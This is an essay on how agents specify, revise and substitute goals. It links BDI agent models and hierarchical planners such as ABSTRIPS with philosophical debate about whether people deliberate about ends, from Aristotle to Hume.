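The agent works down the list from the top, skipping any entry that conflicts with those she has already chosen or that she knows to be impossible. In the example, getting a PhD is incompatible with either being rich or being happy, so she skips it and pursues wealth and happiness. Then she goes bankrupt, and always being rich becomes impossible. The PhD is now the highest goal she can achieve, so she pursues it and drops happiness. She also drops hard work and energy, because those entries include being rich.

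### Does this make plans too unstable?

Agents like this may give up too easily. Bratman meant plans to spare the agent constant deliberation, and a plan cannot do that if its parts disappear whenever circumstances change. Khan and Lespérance concede that their agent's intentions are less persistent than Bratman's. The bankrupt agent stops pursuing happiness although she has neither achieved it nor decided to drop it, and it has not become impossible. In effect, her filter override works automatically whenever she can pursue a higher-priority goal. Khan and Lespérance suggest that a later version could limit it to specific conditions.

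But not every reason for dropping a subgoal threatens stability. If her cousin calls off the wedding, the traveller loses nothing useful by forgetting the taxi. Her commitment to taking it focused her reasoning on how to get to the wedding, which she no longer needs to work out. Keeping that commitment would waste the effort that stable plans are supposed to save.

Obstacles are harder to handle because they may be temporary. Suppose the taxi rank is empty but a taxi will arrive in two minutes. A CANPLAN2 traveller stuck at the rank with a usable bus plan will switch to the bus, even if the bus takes half an hour longer. Sardina and Padgham note that their language has no way to suspend an intention and wait. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) later specified how an agent could suspend and resume goals as well as drop or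 abort them. Such an agent could put the taxi plan on hold, but it would still need a way to decide how long to wait.

The objection is strongest when the agent drops a workable means because something better has turned up. CANPLAN2 largely avoids this. If the shop has soda, the agent does not abandon the soda merely because the water looks more refreshing. But the agent also misses some real improvements. For example, a traveller who could still get a taxi would not give up on it because a friend offered her a lift.

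In *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, Leask, Alechina and Logan base an agent's commitment to its goals on the steps it has already taken. The agent compares whole courses of action, and its commitments to both top goals and subgoals grow as it acts. They reject the usual scheme, in which the agent commits firmly to top goals and less firmly to subgoals. When the agent changes course, it must continue from its past steps and discard as few of them as possible. If the traveller has bought her train ticket and then changes from a taxi to a bus, she should discard her steps towards the taxi but keep the ticket. However, the agent applies this rule only to the courses of action it most prefers, so a sufficiently attractive new option can still override everything it has done.

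In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani returns to the filter override. He distinguishes reconsidering an intention, which only reopens the question, from revising it. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough by a measure the agent can check with almost no effort. Suppose the traveller needs three minutes to compare routes, and her phone reports a traffic change every five minutes. If she reconsiders after every report, she spends more than half her time deciding. If she checks only the arrival time, and reconsiders only when another route would save her 15 minutes, she can dismiss most reports at a glance.

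Such a check will sometimes be wrong. Cariani points out that if the check could predict perfectly which options the agent would choose after deliberating, there would be no need to deliberate. The traveller might miss a route that takes as long as the taxi but costs far less. That risk is worth taking to get to the station on time, provided that the check applies to better options and not to goals whose purpose no longer exists.

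Even then, the agent has to be sure that the subgoal serves no other purpose, because other plans can come to depend on it after the agent adopts it. If the traveller has told a neighbour that he can share her taxi, the taxi still has a purpose when her cousin calls off the wedding. An agent that records only one parent for each goal would cancel the taxi and leave the neighbour without a ride.

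## Making a generic aim concrete

A BDI agent's rules for keeping or dropping a goal work only if the agent can tell whether it has reached the goal. The traveller can tell, because she is either in a taxi or not. But people also have aims such as "get fitter", which they must make more specific before they can act on them or know when they have done enough.

Suppose Ruth decides in January to get fitter. She can jog five kilometres in 38 minutes, and she aims to run the distance in under 30 by June. In April she injures her knee, and her doctor tells her not to run until autumn. Whether she has lost her goal or only her way of reaching it depends on what she decided in January.

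### What Ruth may have decided

She may have chosen running as her way of getting fitter. This is plan specification, in which she makes a generic aim concrete by choosing a particular way to pursue it, without changing the aim. Or she may have decided that, for her, getting fitter means running that distance in that time. This is goal specification, in which she defines more exactly what would count as achieving the aim.

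Let *S* be the set of outcomes that would count as success, and *C* the set of courses of action her plan leaves open. *S*′ and *C*′ are the corresponding sets after her decision, and ⊂ means "is part but not all of".

- plan specification: *S*′ = *S* and *C*′ ⊂ *C*
- goal specification: *S*′ ⊂ *S*

Specifying a goal usually shrinks *C* too, because fewer courses of action lead to an outcome in the smaller set. The table shows how much of *S* Ruth would lose by specifying her goal.

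| Ruth in June | "Get fitter" | "Five kilometres in under thirty minutes by June" |
|---|---|---|
| Runs five kilometres in 28 minutes | Success | Success |
| Runs five kilometres in 31 minutes | Success | Failure |
| Has not run since April, but can swim a kilometre and has a slower resting pulse | Success | Failure |
| Is slightly less out of breath on the office stairs | Unclear | Failure |

If Ruth specified only her plan, the injury rules out her means but doesn't change *S*, so she should look for another way to get fitter, such as swimming. If she specified her goal, the outcome of swimming no longer counts as success for her. She could ask another doctor whether she can run in a brace, or accept that she has failed. She could also postpone the run until October, but that would change what counts as success again, because the date was part of the goal.

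Seeing Ruth at the pool in May doesn't establish that running was only a plan, though an observer would probably conclude that it was. She may be swimming to stay in shape for a run in the autumn, or as a consolation for a year she regards as wasted. Her absence from the pool wouldn't settle the question either, because she may be unable to swim. The guarantee test is more informative. Would she still care about the run if she could be certain of being as fit in June as the running would have made her?

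She may also have chosen different parts of the target for different reasons. Suppose that after the injury she aims to swim a kilometre in under 25 minutes by June. She has given up running but kept the deadline, which suggests that running was part of her plan and the date was part of her goal. The thirty-minute limit may have been only a way to measure her fitness, chosen because time is easier to measure directly. In that case she needs a new measure, such as her pulse.

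### Filling in a plan level by level

Planning programs have long specified plans in this way. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) describes ABSTRIPS, a modification of STRIPS that plans in outline first and adds detail afterwards. It ranks each operator's preconditions by a number called criticality. At the top level, it plans with only the most critical preconditions. Once it has a plan, it moves down a level, adds the next most critical preconditions, and inserts steps to meet them.

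Ruth's choice might look like this, with criticality in brackets:

| Operator | Preconditions | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Train by running | sound knees (3), has running shoes (2), at the park (1) | fitter |
| Train by swimming | can swim (3), has a pool pass (2), at the pool (1) | fitter |
| Buy shoes | at the shop (1) | has running shoes |
| Buy a pass | at the pool (1) | has a pool pass |

A further operator takes her from place to place. In January her knees are sound, and the planner proceeds as follows:

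1. At level 3, it finds the plan "train by running".
2. At level 2, it notices that she has no shoes, and the plan becomes "buy shoes, train by running".
3. At level 1, it adds the journeys: "go to the shop, buy shoes, go to the park, train by running".

The goal at every level is "fitter", so *S* never changes. When the knee fails, the planner starts again at the top, rules out running, and chooses swimming. It then adds the steps of getting a pass and travelling to the pool.

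The order saves work. If sound knees had a criticality of 1, the planner would plan how to buy the shoes before discovering that Ruth couldn't run. ABSTRIPS gives the highest rank to conditions that no operator can change, and sound knees get that rank because no operator in Ruth's table can heal a knee. Sacerdoti reports that planning this way significantly increases problem-solving power. In favourable cases the saving is exponential, because the planner replaces one long search with several short ones.

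The gains depend on the details not interfering with each other. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* finds that the method implicitly assumes this, and that the planner can perform worse when the assumption is false. Suppose running also requires a paid race entry, and Ruth can afford the entry or the shoes but not both. The outline "train by running" looks sound at level 3, but the planner may try many ways of buying both before it discards the outline.

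An ABSTRIPS plan is complete before anyone acts on it, whereas Bratman's partial plans may still have gaps when the agent starts acting. Neither kind of refinement makes the goal more exact. In the planner, "fitter" is a symbol that two operators add, and it doesn't specify how fit. Whoever wrote the table decided that either kind of training would be enough, and so determined what would count as success.

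### Causes of an end and ways of constituting it

In Ruth's table, training causes her to become fitter. Other choices that make an aim concrete are more closely connected to it. Hobbs and Gordon treat Pat's flying to Toronto and his going there as two distinct events, linked by a relation they call "gen", for "generates". If *e*₁ generates *e*₂ and *e*₁ really happens, then *e*₂ happens too. Pat's flight does not cause him to go to Toronto, because in flying there he is already going there.

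A cause gives no such guarantee. In Hobbs and Gordon's theory, it is the event that people regard as central in a "causal complex", which contains everything that has to happen or hold for the effect to occur. Only the whole complex ensures the effect. Ruth could complete every training session, catch a serious illness in the last week and end up no fitter than before. Her case contains both relations:

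twelve weeks of running → *causes* → being able to run five kilometres in under thirty minutes → *constitutes* → being fitter than in January

The last arrow depends on her starting fitness. If she could already run the distance in 27 minutes, she could run it in 29 minutes in June and meet the target without getting any fitter.

Choosing a constituent of a goal can specify either the goal itself or a plan for achieving it. In the Toronto example, flying there would constitute Pat's going to Toronto. If fog closes the airport and he happily takes the train, flying was only his plan. If he wanted the trip to be his first flight, he had narrowed his goal, and the train won't satisfy it. Hobbs and Gordon generally take a goal to be a type of event that many particular events could satisfy. Flying to Toronto is a narrower type than going there, but Pat can choose to fly and still count getting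 there another way as success.

Their rules for adopting subgoals concern causing and enabling, so they don't cover this choice. An extra rule could cover it: an agent who wants *e*₂, and believes that *e*₁ would generate it, will normally want *e*₁.

Both relations can supply a reason for acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* explains the philosopher Candace Vogler's "calculative" view, on which almost any reason to do something is that it is a step towards completing an action or a part of some larger whole. A cook who keeps chopping nuts after finishing the salad no longer has this kind of reason. There is a much older dispute about whether thinking about the parts of an end is thinking about means.

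### Do people deliberate about ends?

Aristotle writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They assume the end and reason backwards from it to something they can do, choosing the easiest and best means if there are several. Aristotle therefore says that we wish for an end, such as health, and choose the acts that will bring it about.

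On this account, Ruth deliberated if she was working out how to get fitter. It is less clear what she was doing if she was working out what getting fitter would consist of. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, allows for the second case by distinguishing two senses of Aristotle's phrase translated as "means", which is literally closer to "things towards the end". In one sense, a cloak is a means of covering a cold body and a drug is a means of relieving pain. In the other, something is "towards" an end if its existence in itself counts as partly or wholly realising that end. Wiggins holds that, for Aristotle, finding and specifying the end is an intellectual problem that belongs to practical wisdom.

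This reading is most attractive for Aristotle's highest end, *eudaimonia* or flourishing, which has much the same role as the single top goal of "thriving" in Hobbs and Gordon's theory. Flourishing has parts, such as health, friendship and virtue. A person who works out which friendships to keep seems to be thinking about what flourishing is as well as how to get it.

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai titled a 1962 paper "Deliberation is of Ends", and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* credits him with the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. This view has some merit, since once Ruth knows what she wants to be able to do in June, a coach could write her training schedule. But when she chooses between swimming and cycling after the injury, she is surely reasoning about what to do, and she need not reconsider what fitness is. A defender of Kolnai could reply that she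 must also weigh cost, pleasure and time, which involve ends too, but she can weigh them without changing what any of them consists in.

Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, argues that Aristotle meant it literally when he wrote that we do not deliberate about ends. If "things towards the end" includes what counts as the end, then "deliberating about the end" has no meaning left, and his distinction disappears. Some scholars reply that the doctor deliberated earlier, when he decided to become a doctor. Cammack answers that Aristotle insisted deliberation must stop somewhere. She adds that when he discusses what our ends are, he uses verbs such as "search for" and "define" instead of the verb for deliberating. For him, deliberation concerns only practical matters within our power, and our ends come from nature. People can still reason about their ends in other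 ways, perhaps including specification.

Cammack and Wiggins therefore disagree more about Aristotle's word for Ruth's reasoning than about whether such reasoning is possible. Cammack's complaint about the lost distinction does count against anyone who classes every constituent of an end as a means. The definitions of *S* and *C* avoid this problem, because a constituent belongs to the plan if the agent would accept a different one in its place, and to the goal if she would not.

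In a study of Aristotle's ethics, Jagannathan objects that specification cannot explain how deliberation leads from a wish to a choice. Ruth can go from wanting fitness to wanting stamina, then to wanting a certain running time, and still have only a more exact wish. Jagannathan proposes that deliberation is an open-ended search for an action that would realise the end, and that this search may involve specification. This seems right about Ruth, who must at some point decide on an action, such as going for a run.

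### Is the specified goal the same goal?

Plan specification does not change the goal, even if Ruth starts to call the run "my goal", because the success conditions stay the same. Goal specification is harder to classify.

In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) defines specification as a relation between two ends or two norms, and presents it as an alternative both to deducing what to do from a rule and to reasoning from ends to means. He argues that the ends and norms we start with need not be "absolute", that is, they need not apply to every possible act without exception. Suppose Ruth resolves to train every day, then changes this to "every day unless I'm ill". The new version contradicts her resolution if the original allowed no exceptions, but only spells it out if the original was never meant so strictly.

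A vague aim therefore has clear successes, clear failures and unsettled cases. Ruth's slightly easier climb up the office stairs is an unsettled case. If she decides that it isn't enough, she makes her aim more exact without rejecting any clear success. She would be rejecting a clear success if she decided that swimming a kilometre with a slower pulse wasn't enough either.

Anyone who achieves the specified goal also achieves the original one, but that is not enough to show that the goal has stayed the same. Someone who wanted a dog and now wants only a spaniel would still get a dog by getting a spaniel. But her goal has changed, because she would now turn away a terrier that would have delighted her a month ago.

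A better argument is that the original aim remains the standard for judging the specified one. Callard explains that, for Aristotle, the end must stay fixed throughout deliberation, and compares practical reasoning to geometry. A geometer constructing a square inside a circle must follow the rules, not just draw something that looks like a square. Someone who seeks health must likewise seek it in a way that keeps it good for her. If Ruth took painkillers and ran on her injured knee, she might finish in under thirty minutes but ruin her chances of getting fitter. She can recognise this as a mistake only if she still wants to be fitter. But if she would drop the target whenever it stopped serving her fitness, the target was a plan all along. The argument therefore shows that the original aim survives, but only because she had specified her plan for achieving it.

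What Ruth adds to the aim must also come from somewhere. In his earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson asks how anyone can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily, and observes that a person's other ends bear on how best to do it. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, reports that Richardson criticises the intuitive balancing of moral principles as arbitrary, so the question is pressing for him. Perhaps Ruth chose running because her daughter runs on Saturdays, which is a good reason but not one about fitness. If she now refuses to count swimming as success because she wants to run with her daughter, she has acquired a goal that "get fitter" did not contain. This favours calling the result a new goal.

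Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, discusses an aim that was almost entirely unsettled. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the contractor Matra Transport invested about half a billion francs in Aramis, a transport system whose passengers would enter a destination and ride there without changing trains. A commuter might say that someone should build it, but Millgram replies "build what?", because the description was not yet definite enough for suppliers to bid on a part. This is awkward for the view that specification preserves a goal the agent already had, since there was hardly a goal to preserve. Still, a system that made passengers change trains would clearly have failed, even though few if any designs would clearly have succeeded. A design could settle the unclear cases without rejecting anything its backers had definitely wanted.

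The "same goal" answer is hardest to defend when such a project is divided. Suppose one team designs small cars that wait at each station, another designs long trains whose carriages uncouple for different destinations, and each would regard the other's system as a failure. The teams now have different goals, so they cannot both still have the original one. Even when specification only settles open cases, then, the new goal cannot be strictly identical to the old one. It is better to say each team's goal continues the original, much as two finished novels could develop the same outline, because neither team has given up anything it wanted. If Ruth no longer counts swimming as success, she has given up something she wanted, so "new goal" is the right answer in her case.

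The hardest case for the "new goal" answer is a discovery about what a goal involves. Suppose a man wants to be a good friend and thinks this means keeping his friends cheerful. He later comes to believe that it also means telling them unwelcome truths. Some evenings he would once have counted as clear successes now seem like failures to him, which suggests that he has a new goal. But he would say that he always wanted to be a good friend and had misunderstood what that involved. Wiggins's reading of Aristotle supports him. On that reading, we wish for the good because we think it good, so we can be wrong about what it is.

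The man now thinks it would have been a mistake to be satisfied earlier. Ruth need not think swimming would have been a mistake in January, since she may have just stopped wanting that kind of fitness. He has corrected his understanding of one goal, while she has exchanged a broad goal for a narrower one. A planning program that stores its goal as a condition cannot distinguish these cases, because in both, one condition replaces another. Even a program that transforms its own goals would need to record why it changed the condition.

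## The argument that true goal substitution does not occur

Ruth set out to get fitter and now counts only running with her daughter as success, so she seems to have given up one goal for another. But perhaps she wanted a good life all along. In January she expected fitness to give her one, and by June she expected more from Saturday mornings in the park. On that account she kept her goal and revised her plan. The general claim, that every apparent exchange of goals has an explanation of this kind, rests on an argument with four premises:

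1. Apart from one top goal, an agent adopts every goal because it believes that the goal serves a higher one.
2. A goal that an agent holds for that reason is part of its plan for the higher goal.
3. When the agent exchanges such a goal for another, the new goal serves the same higher goal.
4. Reasoning never replaces the top goal.

Therefore, whenever an agent exchanges one goal for another, it only changes its plan for a higher goal.

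The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. Premise 4 is only about reasoning, so if the top goal could change in some other way, all four premises could be true and the conclusion false. In premise 3, "the same higher goal" need not be the next one up. If the traveller gives up her cousin's wedding to go hiking, the hike does not help her get to the station or onto the train, so any goal it shares with the taxi must be further up the chain, perhaps at the very top. If there is only one top goal, premise 3 follows from premise 1, because the new goal must serve the top goal too.

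Hobbs and Gordon come closest to making this argument. Their theory implies a version of each premise, but they never conclude that agents do not substitute goals.

### A single goal for every agent

The theory has a rule that produces new goals from old ones, and an assumption that gives the rule somewhere to start. Let *g*₂ be the state of agent *a*'s wanting *e*₂, and *g*₁ the state of its wanting *e*₁. In its final form, the rule is roughly:

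goal′(*g*₂, *e*₂, *a*) ∧ believe(*a*, cause(*e*₁, *e*₂)) ∧ etc → ∃*g*₁ [goal′(*g*₁, *e*₁, *a*) ∧ cause(*g*₂, *g*₁) ∧ subgoal(*e*₁, *e*₂, *a*)]

This is the familiar step from a wanted result to whatever the agent believes would cause it. The "etc" stands for unstated conditions, which let the rule have exceptions. Another axiom defines a subgoal as a goal that the agent has along with a higher one, and that it believes is among the things that would together bring about the higher one.

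The rule only turns goals into further goals, so something has to supply the first. In their 2005 paper, Hobbs and Gordon note that people sometimes call it a mystery where goals come from, and they get around the difficulty with a stipulation:

agent(*a*) → goal(*a*, thrive(*a*))

In this theory, every agent has the goal of thriving, and its other goals come from its beliefs about what will make it thrive. If the traveller believes that attending the wedding will help her thrive, the rule for subgoals gives her the goal of attending. Her beliefs about trains, stations and taxis then give her the rest of her chain of goals. Because the subgoal relation is transitive, getting a taxi is a subgoal of thriving. The stipulation that every agent has the goal of thriving has no "etc", unlike the rule for subgoals, so no agent can stop wanting to thrive, by reasoning or otherwise.

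The same paper also defines desires in terms of beliefs. An agent desires *e* if it believes that *e* is part of something, *e*₃, that would cause it to thrive:

desire(*a*, *e*) ≡ believe(*a*, part(*e*, *e*₃)) ∧ believe(*a*, cause(*e*₃, thrive(*a*)))

A goal is then a desire that the agent has decided to achieve. On this definition, a traveller who stops desiring to attend the wedding has changed her mind about a matter of fact. Hobbs and Gordon grant that desires do not feel like beliefs, and say only that one can "in part" model them as beliefs.

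They also describe how an agent explores alternatives. It thinks through a series of small causal diagrams, and one permitted move is to replace one cause of an event with another. When the traveller switches from the taxi to the bus, "at the station" stays in the diagram and its cause changes, which is the kind of exchange premise 3 describes.

Hobbs and Gordon (2010) call it "formally convenient" to assume that each agent has one plan for thriving, which it is always developing, carrying out and revising. Their main reason is that this assumption replaces the hard question of how an agent comes to have goals at all with planning questions about what the agent believes will cause what and which subgoals it should choose.

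They deliberately leave thriving undefined because cultures and individuals differ so much. For most people it includes staying alive and having pleasant experiences. But a soldier may decide that he thrives best when his country does, and die for it. A man in great pain may see death as the best way to thrive, while a religious ascetic chooses to live in pain to gain eternal life. They think a good theory should be able to express all these beliefs without choosing among them.

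The single plan also lets them rank goals by importance. The higher a goal is in the plan, the more the agent would have to replan if it could not achieve that goal. If no taxi comes, the traveller replaces one step, but if her cousin calls off the wedding, she also drops every step below it. More exactly, one goal is more important than another if every reason for wanting the second serves the first. Suppose she wants the taxi both to reach the station and to telephone the wedding caterer on the way. Both purposes serve the goal of attending the wedding, so that goal is more important than getting the taxi. The rule does not rank reaching the station above getting the taxi, because she also wants the taxi for the telephone call.

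The model also does not rank the wedding against the hike, since neither serves the other. Hobbs and Gordon acknowledge that it leaves open which goal should take priority, although in the model this becomes a question about constructing a plan. They add that a more complete theory would consider how an event affects the agent's chances of achieving its goals. The model places the wedding and the hike under the same top goal but does not explain why the traveller would exchange one for the other.

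### Convention, concept or fact about minds

"Every goal serves thriving" can be read as a convention for writing down goals, a truth about what the word "goal" means, or a claim about how minds work. Evidence for one of these readings may not support another.

Hobbs and Gordon call the top goal formally convenient, which suggests that they intend it as a convention. A convention can be convenient or awkward, but not true or false. Map-makers, for example, measure heights from sea level because it makes maps easy to compare, and no measurement could refute that choice. Hobbs and Gordon also say that they are less interested in how people think than in "the way people think they think". Their project later grew into a book, with a chapter called *Goal Management* (Gordon and Hobbs, 2017).

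Engineers can build the convention into an agent. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes an agent instructed to revise its subgoals as circumstances change, while still seeking the greatest overall gain in its core values. For example, if it plans to put an object on a cupboard, it should aim to put the object in the cupboard instead. The agent changes only its plans as long as its core values stay the same.

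If the claim were true by definition, an agent with two unrelated ultimate goals would be a contradiction. But suppose someone wants her children to be happy and wants to prove a theorem, neither for the sake of anything else. She may be unusual, but the description is not contradictory. Her reasons have to end somewhere, but they need not all end in the same goal. Programs can have this structure too. The agents in *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014) keep a separate tree of subgoals for each top-level goal.

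The empirical claim is that people actually have one goal from which their beliefs generate all the others. This is the most interesting version, and it needs different evidence, such as whether people keep wanting a means after it stops serving its end. A theorist can always *describe* someone's goals as serving one purpose, which supports the convention but not the empirical claim.

### Can the top goal explain any behaviour at all?

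Premise 1 is easy to defend if thriving is left undefined. We can say that a soldier who dies for his country believed he would thrive through its survival, and that a soldier who deserts believed he would thrive through his own. If deserting ruins his life, we can say he was mistaken. Hobbs and Gordon allow for this last case by treating self-defeating actions as parts of plans that rest on false beliefs about thriving.

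Asking the soldier would not settle the matter, because their theory also allows people to have goals without knowing it. In one of their examples, a student studies for a final exam and then spends the night before it out drinking. They suggest that he may be trying to achieve conflicting goals. If he insists that he never thought the drinking would do him any good, a defender of the theory can still attribute to him a hidden belief that it would.

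We can also talk this way about things that have no beliefs. Hobbs and Gordon point out that we can assign a volcano the "goal" of erupting, by imagining an agent who wanted it to erupt, and then treat its parts as serving that goal. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* considers a similar treatment of thermostats and concludes that it is instructive but flawed. One problem with the volcano's goal is that it doesn't help us predict anything, because we choose it after seeing that volcanoes erupt. "Thriving" explains a person no better if it means whatever the person's actions turn out to serve.

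A good reply to this is that the model makes predictions once someone fills in the agent's beliefs. If the traveller believes that she thrives through time with her family, we can predict that she will stay at home if the whole family decides to gather there instead, and that prediction could be wrong. But we could make the same prediction by giving her a terminal goal of being with her family, with nothing above it, so it does not show that the model needs the top goal.

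To find out whether it is, we would need a case in which the two accounts predict different behaviour. Suppose she reads a convincing study which finds that people who skip family weddings have better lives. The study should weaken her wish to go if she wants to attend only because she believes it will help her thrive, but not if she wants to be there when her cousin marries and for no further reason. Many people in her position would surely go anyway. Someone could defend premise 1 by saying that the study measured the wrong thing, and that thriving, for her, includes being at the wedding. But if that answer is available whatever she does, the premise is no longer an empirical claim.

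Other doubts about premise 1 concern the word "believes". Scratching an itch does not feel like planning. Hobbs and Gordon agree, but observe that scratching uses causes to get a result, so a formal theory can represent it as carrying out a plan. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) distinguishes true goals, which the agent represents mentally and which drive its behaviour, from "functions", which are purposes that behaviour has without the agent representing them. For example, scratching might protect the skin from insects even if the person does not have that aim. In *Decision-Making and Goals*, Carruthers (2025) notes that the usual belief-desire model ignores some forms of action.

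These distinctions weaken the idea that all *behaviour* comes from beliefs about thriving, but premise 1 is about goals. Its defender can accept that scratching has a function but deny that it has a goal. The argument then covers less of what people do. For example, it doesn't apply to changes in habits that had functions but no goals.

### Parts of a good life

Premise 2 treats every goal below the top one as part of a plan. This fits goals whose achievement would cause the agent to thrive, but some goals look more like parts of thriving itself. Hobbs and Gordon write that thriving "includes" breathing, eating and having pleasurable experiences, but their rule for subgoals requires the agent to believe that the subgoal would cause or enable the higher goal.

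Suppose a father wants his daughter to be well. If her welfare is part of his plan for thriving, he should accept a substitute that would serve that goal equally well, such as a brilliant career, but he would not. If he refuses because her welfare is part of what thriving *is* for him, so that nothing else could contribute as much, then her welfare belongs to the goal and not to the plan. If he later stopped caring about her and devoted himself to his career, he would still have a goal called "thriving", but it would have different conditions for success.

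So the defender of premise 2 must treat the daughter's welfare either as a plan, in which case the model gets the father's refusal wrong, or as part of the top goal, in which case the top goal can change while its name stays the same. The second option seems more accurate, and it allows the kind of substitution that the argument was supposed to rule out.

### When the new goal serves a different end

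Most everyday exchanges fit premise 3. An agent that knows why it intended to take a taxi can look for another way to achieve the same purpose. Similarly, *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) says that information about goals lets a program replace an intention instead of just discarding it. But the new goal might only resemble the old one. *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* describes turning unachievable goals into *similar* achievable ones, and a similar goal may not serve the same purpose.

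The harder cases involve several ends. Suppose the traveller wants to attend the wedding because she loves her cousin and wants to hike because she loves the hills, and neither love serves a further end. If she gives up the wedding for the hike, her new goal serves a different end from the old one. She may well have compared the two, but it does not follow that she had a higher goal by which to compare them. Preferences would be enough for a comparison, and they need not be goals.

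*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) explains goals in terms of preferences. Planning programs usually treat a goal as dividing outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that do not. This gives a program no way to choose between two plans that both succeed, and no guidance when no plan can. It can also mislead the program, because an outcome that satisfies the goal can be worse than one that does not. A hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas, for example, might get only a few, get them late and slip on a peel along the way.

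They start instead with the agent's preferences over complete outcomes. Split each outcome into a condition γ, which either holds or does not, and everything else, *r*. Then γ is a goal if

(γ, *r*) ≿ (¬γ, *r*) for every *r* with which both are possible,

where ≿ means "is at least as good as". In other words, the agent never prefers to be without γ when all else is equal. For γ to be what they call a strict goal, the agent must also definitely prefer to have it in at least one case.

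In one of Wellman and Doyle's examples, someone prefers not to be out in the rain. If she is out in it, she prefers to wear a raincoat, and otherwise she prefers not to. Staying out of the rain is therefore a goal, but neither wearing nor not wearing the raincoat is, because her preference depends on whether she is in the rain. Wellman and Doyle suggest several ways to describe her wishes better. One is to make wearing the raincoat a goal only when she is in the rain, and another is to find the more basic goal, "I am dry". When she comes indoors and takes off the raincoat, her preferences are the same as before, even though what she wants to wear has changed.

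Premise 3 fits the raincoat case well, since being dry is a plausible higher goal, but it fits the hike less well. Suppose the traveller values attending the wedding at 10, a day in the hills at 6, and a day on a stranded train at 0. She normally has a 0.9 chance of reaching the wedding, but a signal failure cuts this to 0.4.

| Morning | Chance of reaching the wedding | Expected utility of taking the train | Expected utility of hiking | Best choice |
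|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 6 | Train |
| Signal failure | 0.4 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 6 | Hike |

When she hears about the signal failure, she gives up the wedding and goes hiking. The three outcomes have the same values in both rows, so her preferences have stayed the same and only her beliefs have changed. She would still rather be at the wedding, all else equal, so attending it is still a goal by the 1991 definition. Wellman and Doyle point out that planning programs use "goal" both for what an agent finds desirable and for what it has committed to pursue, and that their definition covers only the first. The traveller has changed her goal only in the second sense.

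A single higher goal cannot explain the exchange if each outcome either satisfies that goal or does not, and she always takes the option with the better chance of satisfying it. If only the wedding satisfies the goal, she should take the train on both mornings, because the hike has no chance of success. If the wedding and the hike both satisfy it, she should hike on both mornings, because the hike is certain to succeed. Whichever of the three outcomes satisfy the goal, it gives her no reason to take the train on a normal morning and hike after the signal failure.

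A defender of the single top goal can avoid this problem by treating thriving as a further event that each outcome makes more or less likely. Suppose the agent's chance of thriving is 1 if she attends the wedding, 0.6 if she hikes and 0 if she is stuck on the train. Taking the train then gives her a 0.9 chance of thriving on a normal morning and a 0.4 chance after the signal failure, while hiking gives her a 0.6 chance in both cases. If she simply maximised this chance, she would make exactly the choices in the table.

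The same method works for any agent whose utilities have a highest and a lowest value. The chance of thriving is each utility minus the lowest, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest. A similar calculation is informative in chess because the rules define winning, and a player can value a position by the chance of winning from it, although Wellman and Doyle note that players also care about draws and their place in the tournament. But the traveller's chances of thriving depend only on her preferences, since they are just her utilities divided by ten. Her choices therefore cannot show whether she has a higher goal or only a consistent set of preferences. Thriving can be used as a convention for a very wide range of agents, but their choices provide no support for the empirical claim.

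"Getting whatever I most prefer" is not a higher goal that she had all along, because it does not name a fixed state of affairs that she was trying to bring about. It picks out the train on a normal morning and the hills after the signal failure only because her preferences and beliefs have already settled which option is better. Calling it her goal therefore redescribes the choice in the table without adding a reason for it.

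All of this assumes that she can compare the wedding with the hike. Wellman and Doyle assume that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes, but they also show that a list of goals alone ranks few pairs. It ranks one outcome at least as high as another only if the first satisfies every goal that the second does and the two are otherwise the same. Attending only the wedding and going only on the hike each satisfy a goal that the other does not, so the list doesn't rank them. To get a definite choice, a designer has to specify how strongly the agent prefers each goal.

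If the traveller's preferences had such a gap, nobody could fill in the table. She might still choose, perhaps by tossing a coin. Her wish to settle the matter would explain why she tossed the coin, but not why she ended up with the hike instead of the wedding. Neither a higher goal nor a ranking would explain that exchange. How often people's preferences have such gaps is an empirical question, but if anyone's do, premise 3 is not true of everyone.

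### Hume on reason and ends

Hume defended an early version of premise 4 in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, where he wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argues that reason discovers what is true and false. A passion, such as love or anger, is not a copy of anything, so it cannot be true or false, and nothing that reason discovers can contradict it. He says we call a passion unreasonable only when it depends on a false belief that something exists or that some means will work, and that the passion gives way once we see the mistake.

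If the traveller learns that the 11.05 does not run on Saturdays, she stops wanting to catch it, because that wish depended on her belief that the train would get her to the wedding. But if she wants to be at the wedding for no further reason, no fact could show that wish to be false. On Hume's view, then, reasoning changes what people want by correcting their beliefs, so it cannot change an end that does not depend on any belief.

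Many philosophers reject this view, some on the grounds that people can reason about what their ends consist in. But even if Hume is right, his view supports only part of the argument. He named several basic instincts, including benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children, rather than tracing every want to one end. He also thought that passions change through causes other than argument, especially custom and repetition.

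That exposes the gap between premise 4 and the conclusion. Suppose a woman who loves walking in the hills falls seriously ill, recovers, and finds she no longer cares for it. She takes up the cello and comes to love it as much as she once loved walking. Reasoning did not replace the old end, so the case is consistent with premise 4. But one end has still replaced another, and nothing about the case requires a higher goal that both of them served.

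On the thriving model, she must have stopped believing that hill walking would help her thrive. This may be true by the time she takes up the cello, since she has noticed that she no longer enjoys walking. But it doesn't explain well how the change began, because she learned nothing new about hills during her illness that would have given her reason to revise her belief about their value. It seems more likely that her love of them faded first and her belief changed afterwards.

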